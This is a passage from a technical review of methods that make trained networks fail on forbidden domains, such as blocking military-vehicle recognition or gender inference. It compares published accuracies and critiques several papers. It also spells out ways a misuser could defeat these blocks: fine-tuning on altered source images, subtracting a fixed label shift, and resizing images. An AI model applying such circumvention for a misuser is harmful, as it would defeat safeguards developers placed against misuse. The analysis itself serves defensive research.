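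DSO beats its rival in that comparison, but 40% accuracy is still four times chance level. Wang, Chi and colleagues also counted a method as successful if it brought accuracy below 70% on tasks where an ordinary network exceeds 80%. DSO succeeded on 15 of 16 tasks and GAN-based NTL on four, but this standard is mild, since a misuser might well settle for 68%. When the researchers gave a variant of DSO unlabelled images from the blocked domain, accuracy fell to 10% or less on every digit pair. The variant uses the same kind of wrong label, so DSO's weakness is probably its substitute for the blocked data.

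Another weakness is that the wrong labels follow a rule. If a network always answers one class too high on blocked data, an attacker can subtract one to get the right answer. Wang, Chi and colleagues reply that users would not know the rule, and that random wrong labels also work in their tests on two photograph benchmarks. The second reply is better, because anyone with the weights and a few labelled images could discover a fixed shift.

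### Random styles

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Barrier*, change the style of the images and keep the object. They measure style inside a network. Each channel of a layer responds to one visual pattern across the image, and the mean and spread of those responses describe the image's texture and colouring without recording where anything is. Adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a technique from artistic style transfer, replaces these two numbers:

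AdaIN(z) = σ′ · (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + μ′

Here z is a channel's responses to the original image, μ(z) and σ(z) are their mean and standard deviation, and μ′ and σ′ come from another style. Adding random noise gives images in random styles. Wang, Wang and colleagues mix these with images from the NTL generator and use the mixture as the blocked domain.

They also build a Compact Un-Transferable Isolation domain, or CUTI-domain. Inside the network, they adjust the features of the synthetic images using the means and spreads of source images. They alternate between training the model to fail on the synthetic images and training it to fail on these adjusted versions, which resemble the source more closely. This is meant to bring the boundary between where the model works and where it fails close to the source domain. The model should then fail on more unseen domains, but the closer boundary also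 leaves less room for harmless variation.

On four digit collections, the target-free version reduced average accuracy outside the source from 64.0% to 10.6%, and source accuracy fell by about 1%. The GAN images with the NTL loss reached 12.8% in the same tests, so the additions gained only about two points. On photographs, accuracy from CIFAR10 to STL10 was 14.0%, compared with 35.8% for GAN-based NTL, but the other two pairs differed by little more than a point. *Model Barrier* changes both the synthetic images and the training procedure, so we can't tell from its tests which of the two helped with STL10. The leak through the authorised patch also remained, as a model for patched CIFAR10 still classified 42.5% of patched STL10 images correctly.

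*Model Barrier* counts perspective as part of style, together with texture, saturation, brightness and background. But means and spreads can hardly represent a change of perspective. Changing them can make a street photograph darker, grainier or bluer, but it cannot show the roof of a lorry photographed from the side.

*Say No to Freeloader* introduces CUPI-domain, a successor to CUTI-domain with a more elaborate isolation domain (the P stands for "pyramid"). According to the survey by Hong and colleagues, it uses the same two kinds of synthetic image as CUTI-domain when only source data is available, so it should have the same blind spots.

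### Photo edits in place of a generator

H-NTL needs no generator for its substitute images. Hong, Wang and colleagues designed it to avoid the failure seen in their coloured-digit test, where a network learned colours instead of shapes. In their causal model, an image has content, which determines the label, and style, which determines the domain. Content and style are often correlated. In a wildlife park, for example, camels tend to stand in desert and sheep on grass, so a classifier can learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal.

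H-NTL first trains two encoders, one that turns an image x into a content code c and another that turns it into a style code s. Training maximises

log p(y | c) + log p(d | s) + log p(x | c, s) − KL(c) − KL(s)

averaged over the images. The first term rewards a content code that predicts the class y, the second a style code that predicts the domain d, and the third a pair of codes from which a decoder can rebuild the image. The last two terms penalise codes whose distribution strays from a standard normal one.

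The network for release then learns to copy a classifier h that reads content codes:

L = ‖f(x_s) − h(c(x_s))‖² + λ‖f(x_b) − h(s(x_b))‖²

On a source image x_s, it copies the classifier's output for the content code. On a blocked image x_b, it copies the same classifier's output for the style code, which is close to a guess because style contains almost no information about the class. Hong, Wang and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout.

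With only source data, the method makes the blocked images by editing source images. It uses ten edits from a list of fifteen and applies a random one of the ten to each image in every round of training. The list includes changes of brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness, rotation, small shifts, and solarization, which inverts all pixels above a certain brightness. The paper also mentions blur, but the list has no separate entry for it. Variety matters here, as it did for the GAN. With three edits or fewer, the network still worked too well on the unseen domain, although source accuracy looked the same regardless of the number of edits.

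In tests with the same networks and images, H-NTL did better than GAN-based NTL on every pair of domains. From MNIST-M to MNIST, H-NTL left 13.4% accuracy, compared with 22.9% for GAN-based NTL. From Office-Home's product photographs to clip art, H-NTL left 16.0%, compared with 27.0% for GAN-based NTL and 31.6% for an ordinary network. With larger, 224-pixel images, accuracy on the clip art fell from 35.5% to 10.1%, which is still several times chance level for 65 classes but much lower than the original method achieved.

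The causal model's contribution is unclear. Hong, Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which adds one extra class to the network and assigns every blocked image to it. With real samples of the blocked domain, this did about as well as H-NTL on Office-Home (6.6% compared with 6.7%) and on VisDA, but clearly worse from CIFAR10 to STL10 (22.0% compared with 9.6%). They report no such comparison for edited source images, so the edits alone may account for much of H-NTL's advantage over the GAN.

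### When the source data is missing too

A company may have a trained network but not its training data, for example because privacy rules prevent a client from sharing the data. In *MAP*, Peng, Qu and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that some of a network's weights matter mainly for domains other than the source. They freeze the network and learn a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and removes the rest.

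Learning the mask still requires images, so Peng and colleagues use the network to generate imitation source images. One generator turns random noise into images that the network classifies confidently and that strongly activate its internal features. A second generator reproduces earlier images so that training doesn't lose them. The mask must preserve the network's answers to these images while changing its answers to blocked images.

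In the "source-free" setting, the blocked images are real but unlabelled, and the network's own predictions serve as labels. The "data-free" setting has no blocked images either, so a third generator varies the style of the imitation source images while keeping the features of each class similar. As with the NTL generator, freezing different parts of this generator produces variations in different directions. The substitute for the blocked domain is a variation on an imitation of the source, so it can reflect only what the network retained about its training data.

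The data-free version blocks very little. On the four collections of digits that *Model Barrier* also uses, average accuracy outside the source fell from 61.8% to 45.7%. A network for MNIST-M still classified 94.8% of MNIST digits correctly, down from 98.8%. CUTI-domain got its 10.6% with the same kind of network, but it used the real source data.

Even with real blocked images, the source-free version left about 41%, only five points less than without them, which suggests that the imitation source images are a large part of the problem. Other methods did worse with the same imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained NTL and CUTI-domain on them, the networks lost 69% and 87% of their source accuracy. A mask is safer because it can only remove weights, whereas ordinary training can change all of them to fit the imitations.

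Peng and colleagues treat the data-free results as successful because accuracy fell by a smaller proportion on the source domain than on other domains. With SVHN as the source, however, it fell by 16.6% on SVHN and 18.2% on the others. Few developers would give up a sixth of a model's accuracy for so little protection.

### Comparing the results

None of these papers compares all four methods in one set-up, but three compare their own method with GAN-based NTL on the same pairs of photograph collections. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the unseen collection.

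| Test | Method and image width | Ordinary network | GAN-based NTL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | DSO, 32 pixels | 76 | 70 | 59 |
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | H-NTL, 32 pixels | 61.6 | 63.5 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | H-NTL, 64 pixels | 67.6 | 47.2 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | CUTI-domain | 64.4 | 35.8 | 14.0 |
| VisDA synthetic → real | DSO, 224 pixels | 35 | 34 | 19 |
| VisDA synthetic → real | H-NTL, 64 pixels | 35.6 | 18.4 | 7.8 |
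| VisDA synthetic → real | CUTI-domain | 36.5 | 23.8 | 22.6 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row. For CIFAR10 to STL10, results for the GAN-based method range from 35.8% to 70%, and the paper that introduced it reported 10.2%. The DSO tests also used a different type of network and left out the class that the two collections do not share. H-NTL has the largest gains over GAN-based NTL at 64 pixels, but it may not beat CUTI-domain in the same test.

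Image size strongly affects the CIFAR10 results. At 32 pixels, both DSO and H-NTL preserve most of the ordinary accuracy. CIFAR10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and STL10 pictures are 96, so at a width of 64 the software enlarges the CIFAR10 pictures, which makes them look softer, and shrinks the STL10 ones. H-NTL may have learned to work on soft pictures and fail on sharp ones, especially since its edits include changes in sharpness. Hong, Wang and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why doubling the width cut accuracy from 52.7% to 9.8%. If so, a misuser could get around the barrier by shrinking each picture and then enlarging it.

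NTLBench, the benchmark in the survey by Hong and colleagues, compares NTL, CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain, H-NTL and one non-fine-tunable method on nine groups of datasets. It trains them on real samples of the blocked domain and uses accuracy on both domains to choose their settings, so its results cannot be used to rank the source-only versions. They do show how the losses behave when the substitute is as good as possible. On Office-Home, an ordinary network scored 66.4% on the source domain and 36.9% on the blocked domain, compared with 56.7% and 17.8% for CUTI-domain and 51.1% and 17.0% for H-NTL. CUPI-domain reduced the blocked accuracy to 2.3%, but its source accuracy was only 11.6%, so the model was also useless for its intended purpose.

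The attack that fine-tunes a network to classify altered source images the same way as the originals partly restored plain NTL networks, and it works even better on these methods. On STL10, it raised the accuracy of CUTI-domain from 10.7% to 61.0%, of H-NTL from 9.9% to 63.7%, and of CUPI-domain from 11.3% to 60.6%, compared with 65.7% for an ordinary network. The source-only version of H-NTL may be even more vulnerable, because it relies on the network failing on edited source images, and the attack directly trains the network to classify them correctly.

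### The same classes in every substitute

Like the GAN, all four substitutes are limited to the classes in the source, so none would produce a tank if the source had none. DSO reuses the source images, AdaIN and the photo edits keep the original object, and MAP's third generator is meant to preserve each class.

Wang, Chi and colleagues consider it unnecessary to train against new classes, since a network does poorly on classes it has never seen. But that holds only until a misuser fits a new last layer, and training the network to label a van in fog as an excavator does not obviously damage the features that layer would use.

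This limit may also explain why the approach has stayed with image classifiers. All six source-only methods in the 2025 survey classify images. The survey also lists one method for text and one that covers image generation, but both need samples of the blocked domain, though the text method's samples can be unlabelled. A photo edit can change a picture without changing its correct label, but developers usually restrict a text or image generator because of what it produces. A developer who wants to stop an image generator from drawing weapons needs some example or description of weapons.

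### A new camera is also an unseen domain

Ordinary drift from the source can cause false triggering too. The clearest measurement comes from the DSO tests on Office-31, which contains pictures of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon's website, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. An ordinary network trained on the SLR photographs recognised 96% of the objects in the webcam pictures. The DSO network recognised only 41%, although it still scored 96% on new SLR photographs. When the networks were trained on webcam pictures and tested on SLR photographs, the ordinary one scored 96% and the DSO one 46%. A firm that replaced its camera would therefore lose more than half of the model's accuracy. With GAN-based NTL, which was worse at blocking, it would have kept 89% or 93%.

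DSO's focus on nearby domains makes this worse. A network trained on the everyday photographs of VOC2007 normally reaches 91% accuracy on another collection, Caltech101, but DSO cut that to 30%. On LabelMe, DSO cut accuracy only from 51% to 47%. The damage is greatest where the model would otherwise have been most useful. This is the opposite of what the vehicle classifier needs, because the builder with a new camera has images much closer to the traffic photographs than the drone operator does.

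More varied source data helped only a little. When Wang, Chi and colleagues trained on three collections of everyday photographs together, DSO still reduced accuracy on Caltech101 from 92% to 43%. In another test, they trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches together, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 94% to 71%.

H-NTL may have a similar drawback, because it trains a network to fail on images with altered brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness or rotation. Developers normally add such edits to training so that a network learns to ignore them, since pictures from two cameras differ in the same ways and a slightly tilted camera produces a rotated picture. Source accuracy does not reveal this drawback, just as it does not reveal the general impairment of NTL networks on unfamiliar data.

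None of the four papers tests medical images, so the loss from moving a model to another hospital is unknown. A different scanner changes the contrast and texture of an image, which is the kind of shift these methods train against. Some loss would occur even without blocking. On NTLBench's TerraInc data, wildlife photographs from fixed cameras at different sites, an ordinary network's accuracy drops from 93.6% to 14.9% when it is tested at another site. But a hospital can check an ordinary model on its own scans and correct it with a little extra training. An attacker would use the same kind of training to restore a self-degrading model, so a defence that stopped the attacker would also stop the hospital.

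Wang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that DSO allows only one authorised domain. They give the example of a developer who wants a model trained on MNIST to fail on USPS but work on SVHN, and leave this case to future work. Adding data from other permitted domains to the source would help if the developer can foresee those domains. More recent work on models that combine images and text lets the user choose the authorised domains after release. That would suit the builder with a new camera, but if the weights are public, a misuser could authorise drone footage in the same way.

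## EncoderLock: blocking military vehicles from a text description

EncoderLock, which Ding and colleagues published in November 2024, can start from the words "military vehicles" alone, whereas the source-only methods are limited to the classes in the source data. A language model and an image generator produce pictures of military vehicles, and the developer then trains an image encoder (a feature extractor without its classifier) to be useless on them.

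EncoderLock only defends against probing, in which the misuser leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a new classifier on its features. The threat model excludes full fine-tuning, which changes the encoder's weights. Ding and colleagues assume that the misuser can submit images and receive features but knows neither the structure nor the weights of the encoder. This assumption fits a company that sells features through an online service, but not a developer who publishes the weights.

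Two related papers deal with fine-tuning. Ding et al. (2024), in *Non-Transferable Pruning*, remove weights from the network and report better results than earlier non-transferable methods on a score that covers full fine-tuning with different amounts of data. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to make language models resist unauthorised fine-tuning on many tasks. This method would also block permitted uses, as source-only NTL does.

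Ding and colleagues assume that the misuser can choose any classifier and training procedure, and has about a tenth of the blocked dataset's training images. They also assume that the developer cannot see what users submit after release. This makes sense for a sealed encoder that runs on the customer's own machines, but it is an odd assumption for an online service, which receives every image and could screen them.

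EncoderLock has a version for each of the three levels of knowledge in the threat model: labelled images, unlabelled images, and a theme alone. Ding and colleagues call the theme-only version "zero-shot".

### Changing a few weights

EncoderLock changes only weights that matter for the blocked domain and matter little for the source. In each round, it takes a batch of images from both domains and computes the gradient of each loss, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Each weight then gets the score

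|gradient of the blocked loss| / |gradient of the source loss|

and the method adds the highest-scoring weights to the set it may change. With labelled data, it selects 100 weights per round for up to 100 rounds. In the tests on digits, the labelled version changed less than 0.08% of all weights on average.

The ratio favours weights that are unimportant to the source over weights that are important to the blocked domain. A weight with gradients of 0.02 on tanks and 0.001 on traffic scores 20, while one with gradients of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 5. The score has no term for permitted data, so a weight that matters for tanks and aerial tractors but not for traffic photographs scores highly.

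The selected weights then change to minimise

L = L_S + log(1 + α · L_S / L_B)

where L_S is the source loss, L_B is the blocked loss and α is 1,000 in the labelled version. When α · L_S / L_B is large, the second term is close to log α + log L_S − log L_B, so halving the source loss is worth about as much as doubling the blocked loss. Training therefore cannot gain much by giving up source accuracy. Unlike the NTL loss, this one needs no cap, because the second term never falls below zero and each further doubling of the blocked loss lowers it by 0.69 at most.

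L_B depends on the classifier applied to the features, and a misuser will train a new one. So at the end of each round, EncoderLock starts a classifier from random weights and trains it on blocked images with the current encoder. The next round trains the encoder to make this classifier fail. Training stops when a newly trained classifier can no longer exceed a chosen accuracy, or when the method has changed as many weights as it is allowed to.

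This works well on digits, even with classifiers much larger than the opponent. Ding and colleagues protected an MNIST encoder against use on USPS and attacked it with 16 classifiers of one to four layers, the largest with 136 million parameters. None exceeded 17.89% accuracy on USPS, and twelve scored exactly that. In the standard USPS test set, 359 of the 2,007 digits are zeros, which is 17.89%. The other four scores match the shares of ones, twos and sixes, so each classifier apparently gave every image the same label.

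Such a result could mean that the features contain no information about the digit, or that the information is there but the classifier's training failed to find it. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows how the second case can arise when both the encoder and the classifier are linear. The speed of training depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to the best classifier by at most 1 − 1/κ. A hundred steps therefore guarantee a nearly 40,000-fold reduction when κ = 10, but only a 1% reduction when κ = 10,000.

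Zheng and colleagues train the encoder to raise κ for the harmful task and lower it for the source task. This slows the misuser down but removes no information if the encoder is invertible. A misuser who rescaled the features, or solved for the best linear classifier directly, would be unaffected. Ding and colleagues varied the size of the classifier and the amount of data, and accuracy stayed low even with the entire blocked training set. However, their attackers all used the same optimiser and stopped once progress stalled. Rescaling the features first would be an easy extra test.

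Zheng and colleagues also show that if the harmful and source data vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no linear encoder can make the harmful task as hard as possible and the source task as easy as possible. EncoderLock's results fit this. With MNIST as the source, the labelled version cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, to 1.19%, which is close to chance. On EMNIST, which has handwritten letters as well as digits, accuracy fell only to 32.04%.

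### Blocking without labels

The unlabelled version cannot measure how often a classifier is wrong, so it works on the features directly. It makes an altered copy of each image by cropping it, shifting its colours or blurring it. Let z_i be the features of image i and z̃_i the features of its altered copy. The contrastive loss is

L_cont = − average over i of log( sim(z_i, z̃_i) / Σ_j sim(z_i, z̃_j) )

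where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for features at right angles. The loss is low when each image resembles its own copy and no other. EncoderLock uses it in place of L_S and L_B, which keeps source images distinct and makes blocked images look alike to the classifier.

Ding and colleagues argue that this version needs no opposing classifier because it blurs the features for every classifier at once. But the loss depends on whether individual images can be told apart, while the misuser only needs to tell classes apart. In a batch of 100 blocked images from ten equal classes, the loss is log 100, or 4.6, if the encoder gives every image the same features. If only images in the same class share features, and each class's features are at right angles to the others, the loss is log 10, or 2.3, and a classifier can still sort the images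 perfectly. If training starts from fully distinct images, where the loss is near zero, it can therefore achieve half of the increase to 4.6 without mixing any classes.

Ding and colleagues saw small clusters of classes survive in the features, and the results on digits vary widely. For one type of network (VGG-11) trained on the synthetic digits of SYN-D, the unlabelled version removed only 27% of the accuracy on other collections, compared with 64% for the labelled version. A new classifier still recognised 86.8% of USPS digits. With MNIST as the source, the unlabelled version removed 74% and the labelled version 79%. The theme-only version uses the same loss as the unlabelled version, so it has the same weakness.

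### From a theme to a thousand pictures

The theme-only version needs pictures, which it produces in four steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model, writes ten prompts for the theme "military vehicles".
2. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draws 1,000 pictures from them.
3. An ordinary image encoder extracts features from the pictures and measures how similar the pictures from each pair of prompts are.
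4. GPT-4 receives the similarities and rewrites the prompts that are too much alike. The process repeats until all pairs are dissimilar or the similarity stops falling.

The prompts "antique cannon" and "futuristic tank" produced similar pictures because both have a barrel, so GPT-4 replaced them with more general descriptions of an artillery system and a combat vehicle. The final pictures then serve as unlabelled blocked data.

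The loop checks whether the prompts differ from each other but not whether they still fit the theme. The refined list in Ding and colleagues' paper includes "Deep Sea Explorer, Nuclear Propulsion", "Stealth Surveillance Plane", "Field Support Unit, Healthcare" and "Command Center, High-Tech". Some of this came from the first draft, which included a submarine, a bomber and a "cyberpunk hoverbike". But the first draft specified a "nuclear-powered" submarine and an "armored" medical vehicle, while the refined versions could describe a research vessel and a civilian ambulance. A developer who used this list would train the encoder to fail on things nobody meant to block.

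For comparison, Ding and colleagues also used ten prompts written by hand. These stay close to the theme and include "Tank", "Armored Personnel Carrier" and "Self-propelled Artillery".

### Results on real military vehicles

The main experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image network that had first learned from ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose thousand classes include tanks and rifles. The source domain was Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the blocked domain was a public collection of real military-vehicle pictures. Ding and colleagues protected the encoder, trained a new classifier on its features for each domain, and measured accuracy:

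| What the defender trained against | Accuracy on military vehicles | Accuracy on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary encoder) | 60.55% | 96.59% |
| Real pictures with labels | 11.48% | 94.17% |
| Real pictures without labels | 18.34% | 93.43% |
| Generated pictures, hand-written prompts | 41.81% | – |
| Generated pictures, first-draft AI prompts | 38.61% | – |
| Generated pictures, refined AI prompts | 23.69% | 92.86% |

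The versions that used real pictures were tested only on data from the same distribution, while the theme-only versions were tested on held-out data. The unlabelled version and the refined-prompt version use the same loss, so the gap between them shows the effect of having only a description. The gap was about five percentage points with the refined prompts and over twenty with the other two sets. The refined-prompt result is one of the better ones in this literature for generalizing to data the defender never had.

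The hand-written prompts describe the blocked domain most faithfully, so it is surprising that they blocked it least. Ding and colleagues say that the first two sets of pictures were not general enough to cover the theme. Another possible reason is that ten kinds of armoured ground vehicle already have similar features, so the contrastive loss starts high and training changes the encoder little. The features of submarines, aircraft and ambulances start far apart, so the encoder has to change more to make them similar. The refined prompts also reduced source accuracy the most, which fits this explanation.

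If so, the improvement may come more from the variety of the pictures than from their subject. An obvious control would be a thousand equally varied pictures of something unrelated, such as kitchen equipment and furniture. If these also reduced military accuracy to, say, 30%, the theme would explain little of the improvement. Ding and colleagues report no such control, but they did find that accuracy on animal pictures fell little, which is evidence against purely general damage. They also tried only one set of prompts of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck.

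The paper's tests of image quality raise the same doubt. Adding random noise of strength 1, 5 and 10 to the generated pictures raised military accuracy from 23.69% to 32.02%, 37.13% and 46.30%. The paper gives no scale for the noise. If it refers to pixel values from 0 to 255, noise of strength 1 is practically invisible, yet it weakened the defence by eight points. If it refers to values from 0 to 1, the strongest noise hid the pictures completely, yet training on them still cut accuracy by 14 points from the ordinary 60.55%. Cruder pictures also weakened the block. When Stable Diffusion took five steps to draw each picture instead of fifty, accuracy was 46.25%.

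Varied proxy data also helps when a language model should forget a whole subject. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a proxy dataset from a single word such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini divides the subject into ten subfields, writes bullet points for four levels of reader, from primary school to PhD, and turns them into 4,000 textbook chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences become the dataset. Removing steps made the text more repetitive and the unlearning worse.

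Zhu and colleagues tested on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that were not part of the generator's input. Llama 3, an open language model, answered 71.0% of the biosecurity questions correctly before unlearning. With one unlearning method, it scored 49.2% after training on the synthetic textbook and 27.8% after training on texts chosen by experts. Guessing would give 25%. Training on a plain list of key facts left the score at 71.2%. On Mistral, another model, the textbook and the experts' texts both reduced the score from 67.5% to 30.9%. The textbook did less damage to Mistral's college biology score, which fell from 72.9% to 66.0%, compared with 60.4% for the experts' texts. With a different unlearning method, however, the textbook reduced the college biology score to 39.8%. A description can therefore replace real examples for text too, but how well this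 works varies a good deal between models and methods.

EncoderLock's results also depend on the network. Ding and colleagues repeated the military experiment on a vision transformer from Facebook, a larger encoder that had learned from ImageNet without labels. Accuracy on military vehicles was 21.56% with labelled data, 18.15% with unlabelled data and 29.26% with only the theme. Labelled data therefore blocked no better than unlabelled data, though it preserved more source accuracy. Even the labelled version gave uneven results on simpler data. It reduced accuracy on STL10 from 73.5% to 10.5%, but on CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same classes, accuracy fell only from 75.0% to 36.7%. Accuracy on MNIST was still 47.6%.

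Ding and colleagues propose calling an encoder secure if probing it works no better than training a new model from scratch and its source accuracy falls by less than a set limit (they use 2%). Three encoders for digits passed. For military vehicles, they don't report the comparison with training from scratch, but in the three versions with a reported loss of source accuracy, it fell by 2.4 to 3.7 points on ResNet-18, which would exceed the limit.

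A real misuser's pictures may also differ more from the defender's than this public collection did. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how classifiers fail in realistic conditions, uses three varied military datasets. The first contains pictures from public sources in 18 classes, mostly specific models such as the T-72 and the Leopard 2. The second has 289 vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine and labeled by function, such as "military truck". The third comes from video recorded at military and testing sites in France and Norway. Testing one protected encoder on all three would show whether the block still works when the camera and labels change, and it would need no new training method.

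### Guns, cars and animals

Ding and colleagues also tested EncoderLock on three collections of permitted data. Ordinary vehicles (sedans, SUVs, buses and so on) match the "vehicles" half of the theme "military vehicles", weapons from a video game match the "military" half, and animals match neither. With all five versions of EncoderLock, performance fell most on the weapons. It fell only a little on the ordinary vehicles, about as much as on the animals. The paper plots these losses as curves and doesn't give exact numbers.

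A developer cannot reduce false triggering by applying only some of the lock's weight changes, because the changes partly compensate for each other. When Ding and colleagues applied a random half of them, accuracy on the source and permitted data was lower than when they applied them all.

The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on weapons to the gun barrels that weapons share with tanks. They used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. With the ordinary encoder, Grad-CAM highlighted a tank's main gun. With the labelled version of EncoderLock, it highlighted the track, and the classifier mistook the tank for an armoured support vehicle. If the encoder has stopped responding to barrels, it should do worse on rifles and about as well as before on buses.

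This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of heat maps for a handful of pictures, and other facts fit it badly. With the hand-written prompts, the highlighted parts of the tank still included the barrel, yet performance on the weapons dropped most in that version too. All eleven classes in *csgo-weapon-classification* are firearms with barrels, including the AK-47, the Glock and the P-90, so the presence of a barrel cannot distinguish them. For the explanation to hold, the encoder would have to lose the finer differences between barrels, and even then a classifier could use the stock, the magazine or the overall shape.

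A simpler explanation is that the weapons are harder to tell apart. The M4A1 and M4A4 are nearly identical rifles, while a cat and a butterfly look very different, so any general loss of detail would cause confusion between the rifles first. If this is right, accuracy would also fall on a permitted collection of similar objects without barrels, such as bicycle models.

The source data may also have protected the vehicles and animals. Fast.ai, which created *Imagenette*, lists its ten classes: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. The encoder had to keep recognising a truck, a dog and a fish throughout training, which preserves features useful for other vehicles and animals. No class resembles a rifle, so rifles would not have had this protection. If this explanation is right, the garbage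 truck class protected the buses, and a developer whose source data contained no vehicles might find that accuracy on ordinary vehicles fell too.

To separate these explanations, one could paint over the barrels and see whether the protected encoder still does worse than the ordinary one, or remove the garbage truck from the source and test the buses again. Until someone does, the developer won't know which features the encoder has lost. If it has lost barrels, the block may be weak on military trucks, which have none, and may also affect excavators, whose long arms look a bit like barrels from above. The heat maps also show that, with the AI-written prompts, the encoder's response to a green area in a picture of a springer changed markedly. Ding and colleagues suspect that it had associated green with camouflage. If so, the block may also affect the survey company's tractors, which stand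 in green fields.

### Permitted digits

The numerical results for permitted data come from the five collections of digits. Ding and colleagues protected an encoder against one collection, then trained new classifiers on the three that were neither the source nor blocked. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies for the ordinary encoder, the labelled version and the unlabelled version, in that order.

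| Source → blocked | Accuracy on blocked data | Permitted data | Accuracy on permitted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → USPS | 92.7 / 19.7 / 17.1% | MNIST | 95.3 / 12.0 / 94.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST-M | 71.5 / 14.6 / 50.8% | MNIST | 95.3 / 17.3 / 93.3% |
| SYN-D → MNIST-M | 71.5 / 40.9 / 27.2% | MNIST | 97.1 / 97.2 / 88.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | 96.4 / 8.5 / 16.8% | SYN-D | 69.6 / 14.5 / 43.1% |
| USPS → MNIST-M | 65.2 / 15.6 / 9.6% | SYN-D | 87.1 / 60.9 / 31.9% |

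In the first row, the labelled version damaged the permitted digits more than the blocked ones. Over all nine pairs in the paper, the labelled version reduced average accuracy from 83% to 19% on blocked data and from 81% to 60% on permitted data. Without labels, the averages fell to 28% and 68%. (These averages use the ordinary SVHN accuracy of 90.4% from the paper's main results, though its comparison tables give 53.8% for two pairs.) NTL did worse in the same tests, since its accuracy after probing was nearly the same on blocked data (60%) as on permitted data (62%). With CUTI-domain, accuracy on blocked data was still 74%.

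Ding and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap, since the weights that matter for one collection of digits often matter for another. But similarity to the blocked data cannot be the only cause. Using features from a separate network, they found that SYN-D is more similar to USPS (0.89) than MNIST is (0.71). Yet when the source was SVHN and the blocked domain was USPS, the encoder kept 84.8% accuracy on SYN-D and only 12.0% on MNIST. This may be because SYN-D also resembles the source (0.77) much more than MNIST does (0.46). With MNIST as the source, the encoder lost its accuracy on SYN-D and MNIST-M when it blocked USPS, so neither kind of similarity predicts every result.

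In the second and third rows, the blocked and permitted collections are the same but the outcomes are opposite. MNIST-M and MNIST share their handwriting, so one would expect a block on MNIST-M to affect MNIST. It did when the source was SVHN but not when it was SYN-D. A developer would have to test each combination of source, blocked and permitted data separately, and could do so only for permitted uses they had thought of.

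The vehicle classifier's source data contains more vehicles than Imagenette. That should help the survey company, because the encoder must preserve features that distinguish one vehicle from another. The same features help tell a tank from a rocket launcher, so the military block would probably be weaker than in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where nine of the ten source classes were not vehicles.

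## MLAC and SOPHON: defender and attacker drawing on the same dataset

EncoderLock and the source-only methods leave full fine-tuning out of their threat models. Two other methods defend against it by simulating the attack during training. Henderson and colleagues tested one, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), on a small language model. Deng and colleagues applied the other, SOPHON, to image classifiers and an image generator. Both worked well in their main tests, but the attacker's examples in those tests came from the same dataset as the defender's.

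### Simulating the attack during training

Each round of MLAC has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a copy of the model takes K steps of ordinary fine-tuning on the blocked task. In the outer loop, the original weights change to minimise

L = L(source) − average over k of L(blocked, k)

Here L(source) is the loss on the source task, and L(blocked, k) is the copy's loss on the blocked task after k steps. Averaging over all K steps means the copy must do badly throughout the attack, not only at the end.

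The defender fine-tunes the copy on successive batches of proxy data, then measures the copy's loss on another batch from the same dataset. Training therefore optimizes for weights from which fine-tuning on the proxy data does not improve performance on it. Fine-tuning on other data moves the weights in other directions, which the training objective does not cover.

MLAC also strengthens the simulated attacker by training its last layer and learning rate to make the attack succeed. On tasks with only two answers, a network that is always wrong is as useful to an attacker as one that is always right, because the attacker can swap the labels. MLAC therefore applies the best linear correction to the copy's outputs before measuring the loss.

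SOPHON simulates 50 steps per attack. It chooses learning rates and batch sizes at random and sometimes gives the model a new last layer. It alternates these attacks with ordinary training on the source domain. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the fine-tuned copy would require second derivatives, so SOPHON uses an approximation that ignores them and takes less compute.

### Gender in biographies

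Henderson and colleagues used a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Their model was BERT-tiny, a very small version of the language model BERT. It had to keep recognising professions but resist learning to recognise gender.

A network with random weights could learn to identify gender from the original texts with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, presumably because the pronouns revealed it. Pre-training therefore gave a misuser almost no advantage for a defence to remove, so Henderson and colleagues replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", which left only subtler clues.

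The MLAC paper divided the biographies into three parts. The defender trained on the first for 50,000 steps. The attacker fine-tuned on a sample of the second 50 times, with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps and frozen layers. The paper used the third part both to choose the best attempt and to measure its accuracy, which favours the attacker.

After fine-tuning, the protected model recognised gender about as well as a network trained from random weights, regardless of how many examples the attacker had. The paper's "near-random" result therefore means that pre-training no longer helped the attacker, who may still have done better than chance. An older method that removes gender information from the features without simulating fine-tuning had no effect on the attack. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

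The defender and attacker both used biographies from one collection, with the same pronoun replacement. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the protection extends to other texts, such as job applications or forum posts, from which a misuser might want to infer gender. Henderson and colleagues assume that the harmful use is "known and defined" and that the defender has data to approximate it. They list transfer to new but related datasets as future work.

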